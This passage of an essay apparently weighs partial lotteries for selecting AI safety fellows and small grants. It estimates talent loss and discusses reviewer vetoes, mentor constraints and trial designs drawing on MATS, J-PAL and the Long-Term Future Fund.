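Suppose value rises so steeply with ability that the most able tenth of applicants would produce about three quarters of the pool's total value. Strict ranking would capture 41% of that total, and the draw for half of the places would capture 38%. Drawing all 50 places from the top 100 would capture only 28%, so the objection rules out a wide draw. Exempting the strongest applicants from the draw reduces the loss to 7% of what strict ranking would capture, but that is still a lot to give up unless the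 programme gets something in return.

How much talent a partial lottery loses depends on whether selectors can recognise exceptional people, and there is little evidence on whether they can. One senior researcher looked back at 60 junior AI safety researchers and found that the two who did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Two people are too few to settle the question, but if such cases are common, some of the most valuable potential fellows are among the borderline applicants whom strict ranking rejects.

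The strongest applicants may need the fellowship least, because several programmes and employers want them. A fellowship could make more difference to a borderline applicant than to an outstanding one, even though the outstanding one will achieve more. No programme has the data to check this. A lottery among applicants near the cutoff would show how much the fellowship helps them, but would not show whether it helps the strongest applicants more or less.

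### Projects that could do harm

A draw is a poor way to decide about a project that could do harm, such as one that would publish a new way to get around a model's safeguards. A reviewer who sees a serious danger should be able to stop the project before the draw. Reviewers should have the same power when projects are selected by average score. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund approved grants that averaged more than 2.9 on its scale of −5 to +5. If two managers gave a project +5 and a third gave it −1 because she thought it would do harm, the average would be 3.0 and the grant would pass.

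Reviewers also disagree about harm, so a veto can block harmless projects. If each of three reviewers wrongly vetoed 5% of harmless projects, and their mistakes were independent, about 14% of harmless projects would be rejected. A funder could reduce these mistakes by asking for a written reason for each veto and having someone else check it. The problem is smaller for most fellowships, where a mentor supervises the work and can change or stop a project.

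### Mentors and short deadlines

A fellowship can't easily give mentors fellows they did not choose. In 2026, people who had evaluated health programmes suggested that MATS randomise one round among its best applicants. A MATS staff member objected that mentors are unpaid volunteers who want to work only with the best people, and that good mentors are harder to find than good fellows. If a mentor left because they were assigned a fellow they did not choose, MATS would lose all the fellows that mentor might have supervised later.

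The programme could avoid this by drawing only among people whom a mentor has already approved. In Summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people and MATS made 126 offers. If MATS had made 63 offers outright and chosen the other 63 by lottery from the remaining 126 people, every fellow would still have been someone a mentor wanted. Comparing the 63 people drawn with the 63 not drawn could have detected an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations. In practice, MATS would have to draw within each mentor's list, and some mentors list only as many people as they can take. Mentors would also have to accept losing some of the candidates they preferred.

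J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of social programmes, describes a similar design in *Randomization’s capacity for flexibility*. It proposed the design for Pursuit, a selective programme that trains low-income adults in New York for technology jobs. Applicants would agree to the study at the start but enter the draw only after passing the final interview, and two thirds of those in the draw would get a place. Pursuit would recruit more applicants rather than lower its standards, and the researchers would combine several cohorts to get a large enough sample. The trial had not begun when J-PAL described it.

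The MATS staff member also argued that AI may match human abilities within a few years, so every cohort matters, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. If so, a trial that needed five cohorts might report too late to be useful. Several fellowships could instead run small draws at the same time and combine the results. Twelve rounds the size of the invented round could detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, but they would give an average for all the programmes and could not show which worked best.

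Combining results would be easier if draws did not displace anyone. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If those programmes have mentors willing to take more fellows, they could fill the spare places by drawing lots among applicants they would otherwise narrowly reject. This would take money and mentors' time, but no higher-ranked applicant would lose a place.

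### Trials so far

No AI safety fellowship or funder appears to have chosen people by lot. The closest precedent is a set of workshops on rational thinking in the early 2010s, which drew on an online community that included many people worried about AI. The organisers of one early workshop considered randomising admission but took the 25 people they most wanted, and said they might randomise later events. A later study compared workshop attendees with a control group, but its organisers thought the sample was too small to be informative.

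COOP's *Randomized control trial FAQs* describes a trial of a career fellowship outside AI safety, for underemployed graduates who come from low-income families or whose parents did not go to university. A lottery-like process assigns applicants to either the fellowship or a comparison group. COOP tells applicants that it will use the results, good or bad, to improve the programme.

An AI safety programme could also estimate the effect of its fellowship without a lottery, by using regression discontinuity to compare applicants on either side of its cutoff score. It already has their scores, and could check public profiles to see whether they now work in the field, if applicants agreed or privacy law allowed it. The study would need three to four times as many people as a lottery to be equally precise, because it would have to separate the effect of the fellowship from the effect of having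 a higher score.

Among grants, a lottery would best suit small awards for similar purposes. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* gives lightly fictionalised examples of applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, including one for a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research. Since the fund can already identify its closest decisions, it could draw lots among borderline applications for such stipends, after removing any that a manager considers harmful, and compare what the winners and losers do next. Larger grants to organisations differ too much in size and purpose for such a comparison to be very useful.
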